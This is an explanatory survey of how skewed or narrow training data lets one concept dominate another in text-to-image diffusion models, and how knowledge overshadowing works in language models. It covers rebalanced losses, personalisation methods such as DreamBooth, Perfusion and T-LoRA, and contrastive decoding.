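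### Separating co-occurrence from frequency

Rare combinations often contain rare concepts, so a failure on "piano and submarine" might only mean that the model hasn't learned submarines. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, dealt with this by using pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \ln \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

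If one caption in 1,000 contains "castle" and one in 10,000 contains "coaster", we would expect both in one caption in 10 million by chance. If they actually appear together in one in a million, the PMI is ln 10, about 2.3. A negative PMI would mean that they appear together less often than expected by chance.

Qu and Xie calculated PMI from the captions of LAION-400M, a large set of web images, and used FLUX.1-dev to generate images of 200,000 pairs of concepts. They then tested whether a CLIP model trained on the same dataset recognised one object in each image. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The generated images might have shown the unusual pairs less clearly, but the effect also appeared in real photographs, where pasting in a small picture of something that rarely accompanies the main object reduced accuracy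 by up to 10 points.

For generation, as opposed to recognition, the best evidence comes from *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small diffusion models from scratch on computer-rendered scenes called MOSAIC. In one version, each scene contained two objects from ten categories. The researchers left out some pairings, but every object still appeared in other pairs. The models drew familiar pairs well, but they did worse on the missing pairs as more were left out, often drawing only one of the two objects.

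A model that has learned two objects can still leave one out if its training data lacks examples of them together. Many such combinations are missing from real captions. *DOS* (2025) reports that objects with different typical backgrounds appear together in captions less often, and that over 63% of captions in one large set contain fewer than three noun phrases.

Papers sometimes attribute this problem to frequency. *RADIANCE* (2026) uses the term "prior dominance" for cases like a thorny dolphin that comes out smooth, and explains it by the high frequency of ordinary dolphins. In this example, the combination of thorns and a dolphin is rare, although thorns themselves are not.

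### Rebalancing rare and common concepts

*Imbalance in Balance* tests frequency more directly. The researchers kept co-occurrence at zero by using pairs of concepts that never appeared in the same picture. They then took a model that had not been trained on either concept and fine-tuned it on different numbers of pictures. They tested 25 captions for each pair, and a vision-language model checked whether both concepts were present in the right relationship.

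| Pair | Pictures of the commoner concept | Pictures of the rarer concept | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Using five times as much data made no clear difference, but discarding most pictures of the more common concept raised total successes from 10 to 30 out of 50. Success seems to have depended on the rare concept's share of the training data rather than the number of its pictures. Half of the pictures in the balanced set show a submarine, compared with 1% before, so the model would see submarines about 50 times as often in a training run of the same length.

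Discarding data isn't practical for a general model, so the researchers changed the training loss. Diffusion models usually also learn to estimate noise without a caption. That estimate leans towards common concepts, because they make up most of the training data, and it should therefore be worse where a picture shows something rare. The new loss uses the size of this error as a weight:

$$\lvert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) \rvert^{0.8} \times \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y)) \rVert^2,$$

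where $\varnothing$ stands for the empty caption. The second factor is the ordinary loss. If the estimate without a caption is off by 0.2 in one region and by 0.8 in another, the second region gets about three times the weight (4 to the power of 0.8). The weights apply to separate regions, so a submarine can count for more than the piano in the same picture. They also update themselves during training, and nobody has to count concepts beforehand.

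The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on the 31 million pictures, once with each loss. They tested it on the pairs collected by Zhao and colleagues and on 1,000 new prompts that combine a common concept with one at least 100 times rarer:

| Training | Pairs from Zhao and colleagues | Common with rare concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 46.2% | 44% |
| Ordinary loss, with Attend-and-Excite added | 48.4% | 44.5% |
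| New loss for the last of four passes through the data | 51.8% | 46% |
| New loss throughout | 62.9% | 57% |

This small change produced substantial gains, though over a third of the prompts still failed. Most of the improvement came from using the loss from the start, so a late correction doesn't easily undo what a model has learned from skewed data.

It is less clear that the loss works by correcting frequency. An estimate made without a caption will also be poor when a picture is hard to predict for other reasons, such as an object that comes in many designs, so the weight may favour varied concepts as well as rare ones. In a smaller test with five common and five rare concepts, weights based only on frequency raised the success rate from 33.3% to 49.3%, while the new loss raised it to 65.7%. The extra gain could come from weighting regions separately or from correcting for more than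 frequency.

The MOSAIC experiments seem to contradict the idea that frequency matters. Jeong and colleagues made some colours and positions much more common than others, and their models still got over 90% right. Crowded scenes hurt performance more than skewed data did. But every training picture in these experiments showed two objects together, while the piano and the submarine had never appeared together in training. Imbalance may do the most harm when a model must combine concepts that it has only seen separately.

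### Where frequency and variety predict different winners

Low co-occurrence alone can't explain dominance because it doesn't predict which concept will dominate. PMI is the same for "castle, coaster" as for "coaster, castle", so it predicts that the pair will be difficult but not that the coaster will be the one missing. Co-occurrence explains the tea cup better, because coke often appears with a glass, which replaces the cup in the output.

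Frequency predicts that the more common concept will dominate. This fits the piano and the submarine. When the researchers trained on the unbalanced set with a loss close to the ordinary one, the submarine almost disappeared from their example picture. But the prediction is probably wrong for DominanceBench, where famous names dominate everyday objects. Captions presumably mention mugs far more often than any single castle, so if frequency decided the outcome, these prompts would produce plain mugs.

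If the more uniform concept dominates, the castle should win, because its pictures vary less than the coaster pictures. The training loss gives a reason to expect uniform concepts to dominate. Suppose a patch of a picture is light (1) or dark (0) equally often across the training data. Without a caption, the best guess is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25. If the patch is light in every picture of the castle, the word "Neuschwanstein" reduces the error to zero. If it is light in half of the coaster pictures, the word "coaster" leaves the error at 0.25, however many coaster pictures there are. Learning to use the castle's name therefore reduces the loss much more.

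The castle is also easier to learn, because the building fills most of its photographs and always has the same outline. This makes it hard to separate the effect of ease of learning from the effect of variety in this example. The piano and the submarine don't help either, because 30 pictures of submarines can differ from each other as much as 3,000 pictures of pianos do.

MOSAIC provides limited evidence that uniformity makes learning easier. Its models learned to count much better when objects appeared only in fixed areas of the picture. But this restriction reduced variety in position, not appearance, and nothing in those scenes competed with the count. Jeong and Lee tested variety in appearance directly by fine-tuning a model on controlled sets of pictures.

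## What does fine-tuning on narrow data do to the rest of a prompt?

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model, usually on a small set of new examples. People use it to make an image model generate pictures of their own dog, for instance. It also lets researchers choose exactly which pictures of a new concept a model is trained on, and Jeong and Lee used it to test whether a concept becomes dominant because its training images look alike.

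### The same castle, taught from five sets of pictures

Jeong and Lee taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 three new concepts, "sks castle", "sks mountain" and "sks arena", using pictures of Neuschwanstein Castle, Machu Picchu and the Colosseum. The token "sks" means almost nothing to the model, and the training prompts were generic so that the model couldn't rely on what it already associated with the landmarks' names. Training changed only the image network and left the text encoder fixed.

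For each concept, the researchers built five sets of 120 pictures, with different levels of similarity within each set. They grouped pictures by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors, using a threshold of 0.95 for the most uniform set and 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 for the others. Measuring similarity with a different image encoder, DINOv2, gave the same overall order.

Combining three concepts, five sets and two base models gave 30 fine-tuned models. Each model generated ten images for each of 100 prompts. Half of the prompts put the new concept first ("A sks castle with a fountain nearby"), and the other half reversed the order ("A fountain next to a sks castle"), because the first object in a prompt may have an advantage.

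Dominance scores tended to rise as the training pictures became more alike. For the mountain, the most uniform set scored 29.9 points higher than the most varied one on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 7.3 points higher on version 2.1. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of concept and model. The exception was the arena on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the scores differed little between sets.

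The same trend appeared when Jeong and Lee repeated the experiment with the Minions (cartoon characters) and with Van Gogh's style, and when a second vision-language model judged the original pictures. They also considered whether the ordinary word "castle" might dominate by itself. Before fine-tuning, at most 18% of the test prompts for any concept scored above the dominance threshold of 36. The word also can't explain the differences between the five sets, since all of them used it.

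This is the most direct evidence that uniform training images cause dominance, because the researchers varied how uniform the images were and kept the number of images and the test prompts the same. But the effect was much weaker for the mountain on the newer of the two models, and both models are old.

### What else could have raised the scores

A dominance score can rise because the fountain disappears or because the castle becomes easier to recognise. Suppose the fountain gets two "yes" answers out of five in every picture. The score is 36 if the castle gets three and 60 if it gets five, even though the fountain's result is the same. A model may learn a castle less reliably from varied pictures, so part of the trend could come from the castle. Separate results for the two concepts would show how much.

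Making a set more uniform may also change what else the pictures show and how close the model comes to memorising them. Varied photographs of a castle probably include more people, cars and trees, so the model gets more practice at drawing the castle next to something else. Pictures with a similarity of 0.95 are nearly copies, and training on them for 100 passes may come close to memorisation. Jeong and Lee found a hint of a link between memorisation and dominance in the original Stable Diffusion. When a model has memorised a prompt's picture, the prompt tends to have an unusually strong effect on the first noise estimate. They found that this effect was weaker for DominanceBench prompts than for memorised ones, and weakest for the comparison prompts.

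Uniformity also explains the dominance of some famous names better than others. Jeong and Lee measured how much the LAION pictures of each concept differ, using the cosine distance between CLIP vectors. The median was 0.31 for landmarks, 0.44 for fictional characters, and 0.47 for both artists and everyday objects. Uniformity can therefore explain why a castle dominates a coaster, but by this measure the pictures for artists such as Van Gogh are typically no more uniform than those for everyday objects such as mugs. An artist's brushwork may be uniform even when the subjects vary, and CLIP distances may not capture that well.

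In another test, the researchers replaced the most attended word with a general one, such as "landmark" for "Colosseum", and dominance scores fell substantially. This only weakly supports the explanation, because removing "Colosseum" from the prompt would lower the score even if the other object were still missing.

### DreamBooth and the drifting class word

The experiment borrowed its method from personalisation, the practice of teaching a model one particular subject, where a related problem had appeared years earlier. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned a model on three to five pictures of a subject, such as a dog, with the caption "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token that the model has few associations with. The word "dog" lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs, so it can draw this one running or asleep even if no training picture shows that.

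Because every training caption includes the word "dog", the word's meaning can shift towards the one dog in the pictures. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift. A user who later asks for "a dog" may get that same dog. The model's outputs can also become less varied and repeat the poses in the training pictures.

Their remedy is prior preservation. Before fine-tuning, the original model draws about 1,000 pictures of "a dog". Fine-tuning then has two goals at the same time, and the loss adds them together. For a model that estimates noise, it is

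$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(\text{“a [V] dog”})) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \varepsilon' - \varepsilon_\theta(z'_{t'}, t', c(\text{“a dog”})) \rVert^2.$$

The first term uses the pictures of the subject ($z$) and the second uses the model's own pictures of ordinary dogs ($z'$), each with its own noise and step. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, and Ruiz and colleagues used 1. If "a dog" starts to produce only the new dog, the second term grows, and training moves the model back toward producing ordinary dogs.

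They tested the loss by fine-tuning Google's Imagen on 15 subjects with and without it:

| Measure | Without prior preservation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of ordinary class members to the subject (lower is better) | 0.664 | 0.493 |
| Similarity of pictures of the subject to the real subject | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| Variety among pictures from the same prompt | 0.371 | 0.391 |
| Match between picture and prompt | 0.306 | 0.308 |

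The first two rows use the same kind of similarity score. Without prior preservation, a picture of "a dog" resembled the owner's dog almost as much as a picture of "a [V] dog" did. Adding it widened the gap considerably but made the subject slightly less faithful. It barely changed how well the pictures matched their prompts, so it protects the class word more than the rest of the prompt.

The loss also has practical drawbacks. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2024) point out in *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* that drawing the 1,000 extra pictures can take longer than the fine-tuning, and that for some subjects the loss made pictures of ordinary class members worse. They dropped the loss and instead learned a rough vector for the new word, then fine-tuned the model for 200 to 400 steps rather than about 1,000. Real photographs are not an easy substitute for the model's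 own pictures either. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) tried photographs from Flickr, and the results had visible artifacts. The paper attributes this to the photographs differing too much from what Stable Diffusion already produced for the class word.

A class word's old meaning sometimes overrides the new subject. When Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a backpack labelled with the wrong class word, "can", some of the backpacks it generated were cylindrical. On a subset of five subjects, similarity to the real subject was 0.744 with the right class word and 0.454 with a wrong one. The DreamBooth tests changed the loss and the captions but not how varied the training pictures were, so they can't show whether uniform pictures make drift worse.

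### Perfusion: a learned word that takes over the attention

A personalised word can also keep the rest of its prompt from affecting the picture. *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (Tewel, Gal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with Textual Inversion, a method that learns only a vector for the new word and leaves the model unchanged. Attention to the learned word for a dog spread over the entire picture instead of staying on the dog. The model then drew the dog and left out the rest of the prompt.

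The Perfusion method uses the difference between keys and values in cross-attention. A word's key affects where in the picture the word gets attention, and its value affects what appears there. For a teddy bear called Hugsy, Perfusion fixes the key of "Hugsy" to the key of "teddy" and learns only the value. The new word should then get about as much attention as "teddy" would, while the value supplies Hugsy's looks.

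When Tewel and colleagues also trained the keys, the pictures followed the poses of the training images more closely and matched the prompts less well. This supports their explanation better than the attention maps do, because the experiment changed the keys directly. They measured the match to the prompt by overall similarity between text and picture, which doesn't show how often a requested object was missing.

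Locking the key can make the subject too generic. In one failure, a cat toy looked more and more like an ordinary toy as training went on. Raters still slightly preferred the results overall. When they ranked three methods on a scale where 3 was best, Perfusion, which locks the key, averaged 2.18, Custom Diffusion 2.06 and DreamBooth 1.75.

### T-LoRA: less training where the layout forms

Perfusion restricts part of the attention mechanism. *T-LoRA* (Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts how much the model can learn at different denoising steps. It addresses fine-tuning on a single picture of the subject, the narrowest possible data.

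They began by fine-tuning SDXL on only part of the denoising process at a time, where step 1,000 is pure noise and step 0 is the finished picture:

- Training on steps 1,000 to 800 quickly made the model memorise the pose and background, though it also taught the object's shape and proportions.
- Training on steps 800 to 500 gave richer scenes and good fine detail, but a boot came out too short.
- Training on steps 500 to 0 gave the best match with the prompt, but the object was no longer accurate.

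Overfitting was worst in the noisy steps, where a memorised background means the rest of the prompt has little effect on the output. Leaving out the noisy steps doesn't work, because the object then loses its shape.

The method builds on LoRA, which leaves the original weights $W$ alone and adds a small learned correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The rank $r$ of the correction limits how much it can change. T-LoRA lets the rank depend on the denoising step $t$:

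$$r(t) = \left\lfloor (r - r_{\min}) \frac{T - t}{T} \right\rfloor + r_{\min}.$$

With $T$ = 1,000, a full rank of 64 and a minimum of 32, the model can use rank 32 when the image is pure noise, 48 halfway through denoising and 64 at the end. In ordinary LoRA on SDXL, the components of the correction overlapped so much that switching some off removed little information. T-LoRA therefore also makes the components independent of each other at the start of training.

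In tests with 25 subjects on SDXL, the similarity between picture and prompt rose from 0.232 with ordinary LoRA to 0.256 with T-LoRA, while similarity to the subject stayed practically the same (0.901 and 0.900). Raters, however, found ordinary LoRA's picture more faithful to the subject in 60.7% of comparisons. They said T-LoRA's picture fitted the prompt better in 71.0%, and preferred it overall in 67.3%. T-LoRA also raised prompt similarity on the newer FLUX.1-dev, from 0.247 to 0.280.

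Soboleva and colleagues also varied the training data, giving ordinary LoRA one, two or three pictures of each subject against different backgrounds. Similarity to the prompt rose from 0.232 with one picture to 0.245 with two and 0.251 with three, with no loss of similarity to the subject. This agrees with Jeong and Lee's finding that varied pictures help the model follow the rest of the prompt, although here the number of pictures changed along with their variety. T-LoRA did slightly better with one picture than ordinary LoRA with three.

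### Sunsets that nobody asked for

Narrow data can also come from another model. In self-improvement training, an image model draws a picture, a vision-language model acts as a critic, and the image model learns from the criticism. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that the image model can pick up the critic's taste along with its corrections.

Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the picture shows three. The prompt already says four, so the critic can't fix the picture by changing the number. It writes a longer prompt instead, which might put the four monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. A copy of the image model, called the teacher, receives this longer prompt. The model learns to produce the teacher's output from the user's short prompt, so it also learns to add the log and the sunset. The critic's revisions typically expanded prompts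 from 10 words to between 22 and 25, and 59% to 74% of them added a setting or lighting that the user hadn't requested.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues told the critic to describe every scene in one particular style: warm sunset light, cold light or vintage film. This hardly changed which errors it found. They then trained three image models and had another vision-language model check the new pictures for the style. These are the results for the sunset critic, with a score out of 100 for how well the pictures followed the prompts:

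| Model and measure | Original | Learning from the revised prompt | With the user-worded error subtracted | HinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512, sunset light | 1.4% | 87.1% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-Image-2512, prompt score | 31.8 | 31.2 | 37.6 | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, sunset light | 2.2% | 82.1% | 99.6% | 2.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, prompt score | 19.6 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 30.2 |
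| FLUX.2-klein, sunset light | 2.7% | 85.0% | 89.9% | 2.1% |
| FLUX.2-klein, prompt score | 23.5 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The third column of numbers is for a method that compares the critic's revision with a short description of the faulty picture, "three brown monkeys". The difference between them includes the correction from three to four, but also the whole sunset scene. HinT, the method that Li and colleagues propose, has the critic write one description with a gap in it and fills the gap once with "four" and once with "three". The training target is

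$$v^\star = v(c) + \lambda w \, [v(r) - v(\tilde{r})],$$

where $v$ is the teacher's estimate of how to change the noisy picture, $c$ is the user's prompt, $r$ is the revision with the right number and $\tilde{r}$ is the same text with the wrong one. Both versions contain the log and the sunset, which therefore largely cancel out. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $w$ gives more weight to the noisier steps.

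This study varied the skew by putting the critic's scene back into HinT's training target in increasing doses, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A quarter of the full dose raised the share of sunset pictures from 2.4% to 95.4% and lowered the prompt score from 30.2 to 28.2. The full dose lowered the score to 16.0. Telling the critic to add less didn't solve the problem. When the model learned directly from the shorter revisions, it still showed a sunset in 75.5% of its pictures.

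An ordinary critic's habits are far weaker than the deliberate styles, and their effects were smaller and less consistent. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, learning from the revised prompts reduced the share of pictures with a plain background from 62.2% to 48.2%, but on Qwen-Image-2512 it made little difference. HinT raised the share on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 76.2%, so it seems to have introduced a mild habit too.

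An unrequested sunset is an intrusion, but it counts as dominance only if something the prompt requested disappears. Li and colleagues' results on this differ by model. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a vintage-film critic and the error-subtracting method, 99.9% of its pictures took on the vintage style and its prompt score fell from 19.6 to 11.4. The same training gave 94.2% of FLUX.2-klein's pictures that style, but its prompt score rose from 23.5 to 28.5. A style can therefore spread to nearly every picture without making the model worse at following the prompt.

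### Does the same happen in language models?

Fine-tuning can also teach language models things it wasn't meant to. Ruiz and colleagues took the term "language drift" from research on language models, where fine-tuning for one task can gradually erode what a model knew about grammar and meaning. Self-improvement training for language models has a similar problem with style. Li and colleagues point to earlier work that put right and wrong solutions into a shared template so that their common style cancels out.

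Neither finding shows that fine-tuning on narrow texts makes a language model neglect part of a request. Drift is a loss of knowledge, and a style can spread without suppressing anything, as it did on FLUX.2-klein. Comparing a model before and after a single round of fine-tuning wouldn't show it either, because the comparison could reveal a new habit but not whether the narrowness of the data caused it.

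A closer parallel to the castle experiment would be to fine-tune the same language model separately on several equally large sets of texts, ranging from near-copies to very varied ones. Researchers would then give each resulting model unrelated requests and count how often the trained topic or format appeared, and how often a requested element went missing at the same time. Studies of knowledge overshadowing have instead varied the ratio of common to rare conditions in the fine-tuning data.

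## Do language models let one condition overshadow another?

When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a language model answered with Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. The answer fits "North Korea" but not "singer", and is roughly what the model would say if "singer" were missing from the prompt. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce knowledge overshadowing, in which a model ignores the rarer condition it was given and answers for the common version instead.

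If the model does this consistently, the example counts as dominance. According to the researchers, the model does this because texts about North Korea mention its leader far more often than its singers.

### Counting mentions in the training text

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, first looked for overshadowing in OLMo 7B. The model's training text, Dolma, is public, so they could count how often each combination of conditions appears. When they asked for outstanding male nurses, OLMo's list included a woman and a man from soccer. Dolma has 112,177 mentions of female nurses and 5,124 of male nurses. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo answered Albert Einstein.

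In another case, the researchers asked OLMo for female AI scientists, and its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. They probably found no women because of how they searched, since OLMo also named Fei-Fei Li, a woman.

These are a handful of chosen examples, but *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports a similar pattern in ordinary factual questions. When models answered wrongly, the wrong answer tended to be more popular than the right one, or to appear more often alongside the subject of the question. Neither result proves that frequency causes the errors. Proving that would take an experiment that changes the frequencies.

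### The relative hallucination rate

To compare models, Zhang and colleagues divide one rate by another:

$$R = \frac{\text{HR}}{\text{RR}}.$$

The recall rate (RR) is how often the model gives the common answer when the prompt contains the common condition and that answer is correct. The hallucination rate (HR) is how often it gives the same answer when the prompt contains the rare condition and that answer is wrong.

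Suppose, using invented numbers, that most events in the training data took place in Dubai and a few took place in Istanbul. A model correctly answers "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and wrongly answers "Dubai" for 45% of the Istanbul events. Then R is 45/90, or 50%. A second model also answers "Dubai" for 45% of the Istanbul events, but for only 50% of the Dubai events. Its R is 45/50, or 90%, because it answers "Dubai" almost as often for Istanbul events as for Dubai events.

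The relative hallucination rate (HR) counts only the mistakes in which the model gives the common answer. If it answers "Paris" for an Istanbul event, that mistake doesn't count because Paris isn't the common answer.

### What happens when the common condition is 100 times as frequent

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on made-up facts, which the models couldn't already know. There were four tasks: when an event happened, where it happened, what gender a person was, and questions with and without "not". For each task, the researchers built training sets in which the common condition had 10, 25, 50 or 100 examples for each example of the rare one. These are some of the relative hallucination rates:

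| Task and model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, Llama 2 7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Time, Pythia 410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Location, Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Location, Pythia 410M | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |
| Gender, Llama 2 7B | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Negation, Llama 2 7B | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

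The error rate rose with the imbalance in every row, even though the training data also included the rare facts. This is good evidence that imbalance causes these errors, because the researchers set the ratios themselves.

The tasks may not all test whether a model ignores a condition. In a sample of the location task that the team published in 2025, the answer is "Dubai" for five unrelated events and "Istanbul" for a sixth. A model that had learned to answer "Dubai" to any question about location would get a high score for overshadowing. That would be a general bias towards the most frequent answer, whereas in the North Korea example the model ignores one particular word. The negation task is closer to the North Korea example, because its rare and common questions differ only by the word "not".

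### A law in popularity, length and size

The 2025 paper turned these trends into formulas with three variables:

- Relative popularity, $P$, is the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones.
- Relative length, $L$, compares the whole prompt with the part that makes it different. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the researchers count one token for "singer" and six for the rest, so $L$ is 7.
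- Model size, $S$, is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

To control popularity exactly, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. The common and rare sequences shared most of their tokens but differed in one part and had different endings. The researchers varied $P$ from 2 to 100 and $L$ from 1 to 100, changing one variable at a time. The models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters and included five sizes of Pythia, a family of research models. In each case the relative hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the variable:

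$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}.$$

The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. In these formulas, multiplying a variable by ten always adds the same amount to the rate. If $R$ were 30% at a popularity ratio of 10 and 50% at 100 (invented numbers again), it would be 70% at 1,000. At 100,000 it would be 110%, which is impossible, so the line must level off before then. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, Llama 2 7B had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100.

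The researchers then used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict the rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, so a true rate of 50% might be predicted as 46% or 54%. That is a small error for such different data. The formulas don't show how the three variables combine, because the experiments never changed two at once.

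Zhang and colleagues couldn't control the training data of commercial models, so they varied the length of the prompt instead. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive. When they described the box and its contents at greater length, still saying the cat was dead, GPT-4o answered 50%. The longer prompt also resembled the famous thought experiment more closely, so length may not be the only cause.

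The researchers explain overshadowing as over-generalization, in which a model learns the common pattern so well that it extends it to exceptions. In the 2024 experiments, the hallucination rate rose when they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights that usually helps networks generalize. They also derived an upper limit on a model's error for the common statements. This limit falls as those statements become more numerous or share more text, which fits the trend. But it doesn't cover the rare statements, so it can't explain the errors on them by itself.

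### Do larger models overshadow more?

The evidence for the most surprising part of the law, that larger models do worse, is weaker than the evidence on popularity. In the 2024 fine-tuning tests, the small and large models mostly came from different families, with different training data and designs. The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison within one family. On random tokens, Zhang and colleagues reported average rates over the four ratios of 77.3% for the 160-million-parameter model and 82.1% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. At the highest ratio, however, the smallest model had a rate of 95.8% and the largest 92.7%.

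The training was also very unlike that of a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues give the size of the 2025 training data as 1.96 million tokens in one place and 19.6 million in another. Even at the larger figure, a 13-billion-parameter model has over 600 parameters for every token. Dolma has three trillion tokens, or about 400 for every parameter of OLMo 7B. A large model trained on almost nothing but two competing patterns may behave differently from one trained on text that mentions North Korean singers in many contexts.

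Larger models remember more rare facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models by asking for scholarly references on 24 topics and checking over 8,900 of them. Accuracy rose with model size and with the amount of published work on a topic. The papers that larger models recalled correctly were also less cited, with a median of 806 citations for Llama 3.1 405B and 2,419 for the 8B version. The biggest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, still did worse on rare topics, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

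This doesn't refute the law, because remembering a rare fact is different from using it when a common one competes. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tests that competition in recent models, using 30 well-known riddles with a few words changed so that the trick no longer applies. For example, "Feed me I live, give me water I die" describes fire. Changing "die" to "thrive" makes the answer a plant or any other living thing. A model that still answers "fire" has ignored the changed word.

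Nine models answered each question ten times without extended reasoning. On average, they got 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right. The 100 human participants got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles right. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to complete it. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is close to what knowledge overshadowing predicts, and it occurs in models far larger than those Zhang and colleagues trained.

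But strong memory doesn't make the failure inevitable:

| Model | Riddles recited almost word for word | Original riddles right | Altered riddles right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on altered riddles than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, as the law would suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Opus but still solved most of the altered ones. It scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had memorised more. Size may therefore strengthen a common pattern, but something else in how companies build their models can outweigh that effect, so the law doesn't reliably predict how frontier models will perform.

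### Contrastive decoding: subtracting the common answer

If the model answers as though a word were missing, one remedy is to find out what it would say without the word and steer away from that. Zhang and colleagues call their version CoDA. It needs no extra training, but it does need access to the model's probabilities. For the North Korea prompt, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and keep only the plausible next tokens, those with at least 1% of the probability of the likeliest one.
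2. Mask one token of the prompt, such as "singer", and run the model again.
3. Compare the two sets of probabilities. If masking "singer" hardly changes them, the model was probably ignoring it. The method also gives credit for candidates that are plausible only when "singer" is present, because they suggest that the model could still use the word. It combines both signals into a score, and a positive score marks the token as overshadowed.
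4. If the score is negative, go on to the next token of the prompt.
5. Once an overshadowed token turns up, rescore each candidate $y$ by subtracting its log-probability without that token from its log-probability with it:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X'),$$

where $X$ is the full prompt and $X'$ is the masked one. Candidates that were plausible only with the full prompt get a slightly different correction, because they have no comparable probability in the masked version.

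Suppose, with invented numbers and treating each name as one token, that Kim Jong Un has a probability of 60% with the full prompt and 75% without "singer", while an actual singer has 10% with the full prompt and 1% without the word. The scores are ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 for Kim Jong Un and ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.30 for the singer, so the method picks the singer. Without the threshold in the first step, the subtraction could favour a nonsensical token whose probability rose from almost nothing to slightly more.

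Zhang and colleagues report gains on three tests over greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Their best gains are 27.9 percentage points on their own random-token data, 13.1 on MemoTrap and 18.3 on NQ-Swap. In MemoTrap, the model has to give a well-known phrase an unusual ending, such as finishing "actions speak louder than" with "thoughts". In NQ-Swap, it has to answer from a passage in which a different name replaces the real answer.

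| Test and model | Greedy decoding | Reasoning step by step | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, Mistral 7B | 21.6% | not tested | 49.5% |
| MemoTrap proverbs, Llama 2 7B | 28.8% | 30.1% | 41.9% |
| NQ-Swap, Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 19.2% | 26.8% |

CoDA beat the other methods throughout, but the models still failed more than half the time on all three tests. On the other parts of MemoTrap, CoDA improved results by 5.5 to 9.2 points. It helped less in the cases where people would need it most, when the common pattern was more popular or the shared text was longer.

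Newer models may need less help with a task like NQ-Swap. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when the prompt contained a single source, four of five models followed it at least 94% of the time, even where their own knowledge was most certain. But the prompt can also have too much influence. The same paper cites earlier work in which models abandoned an answer they knew in over 60% of cases when an irrelevant passage was placed before the question.

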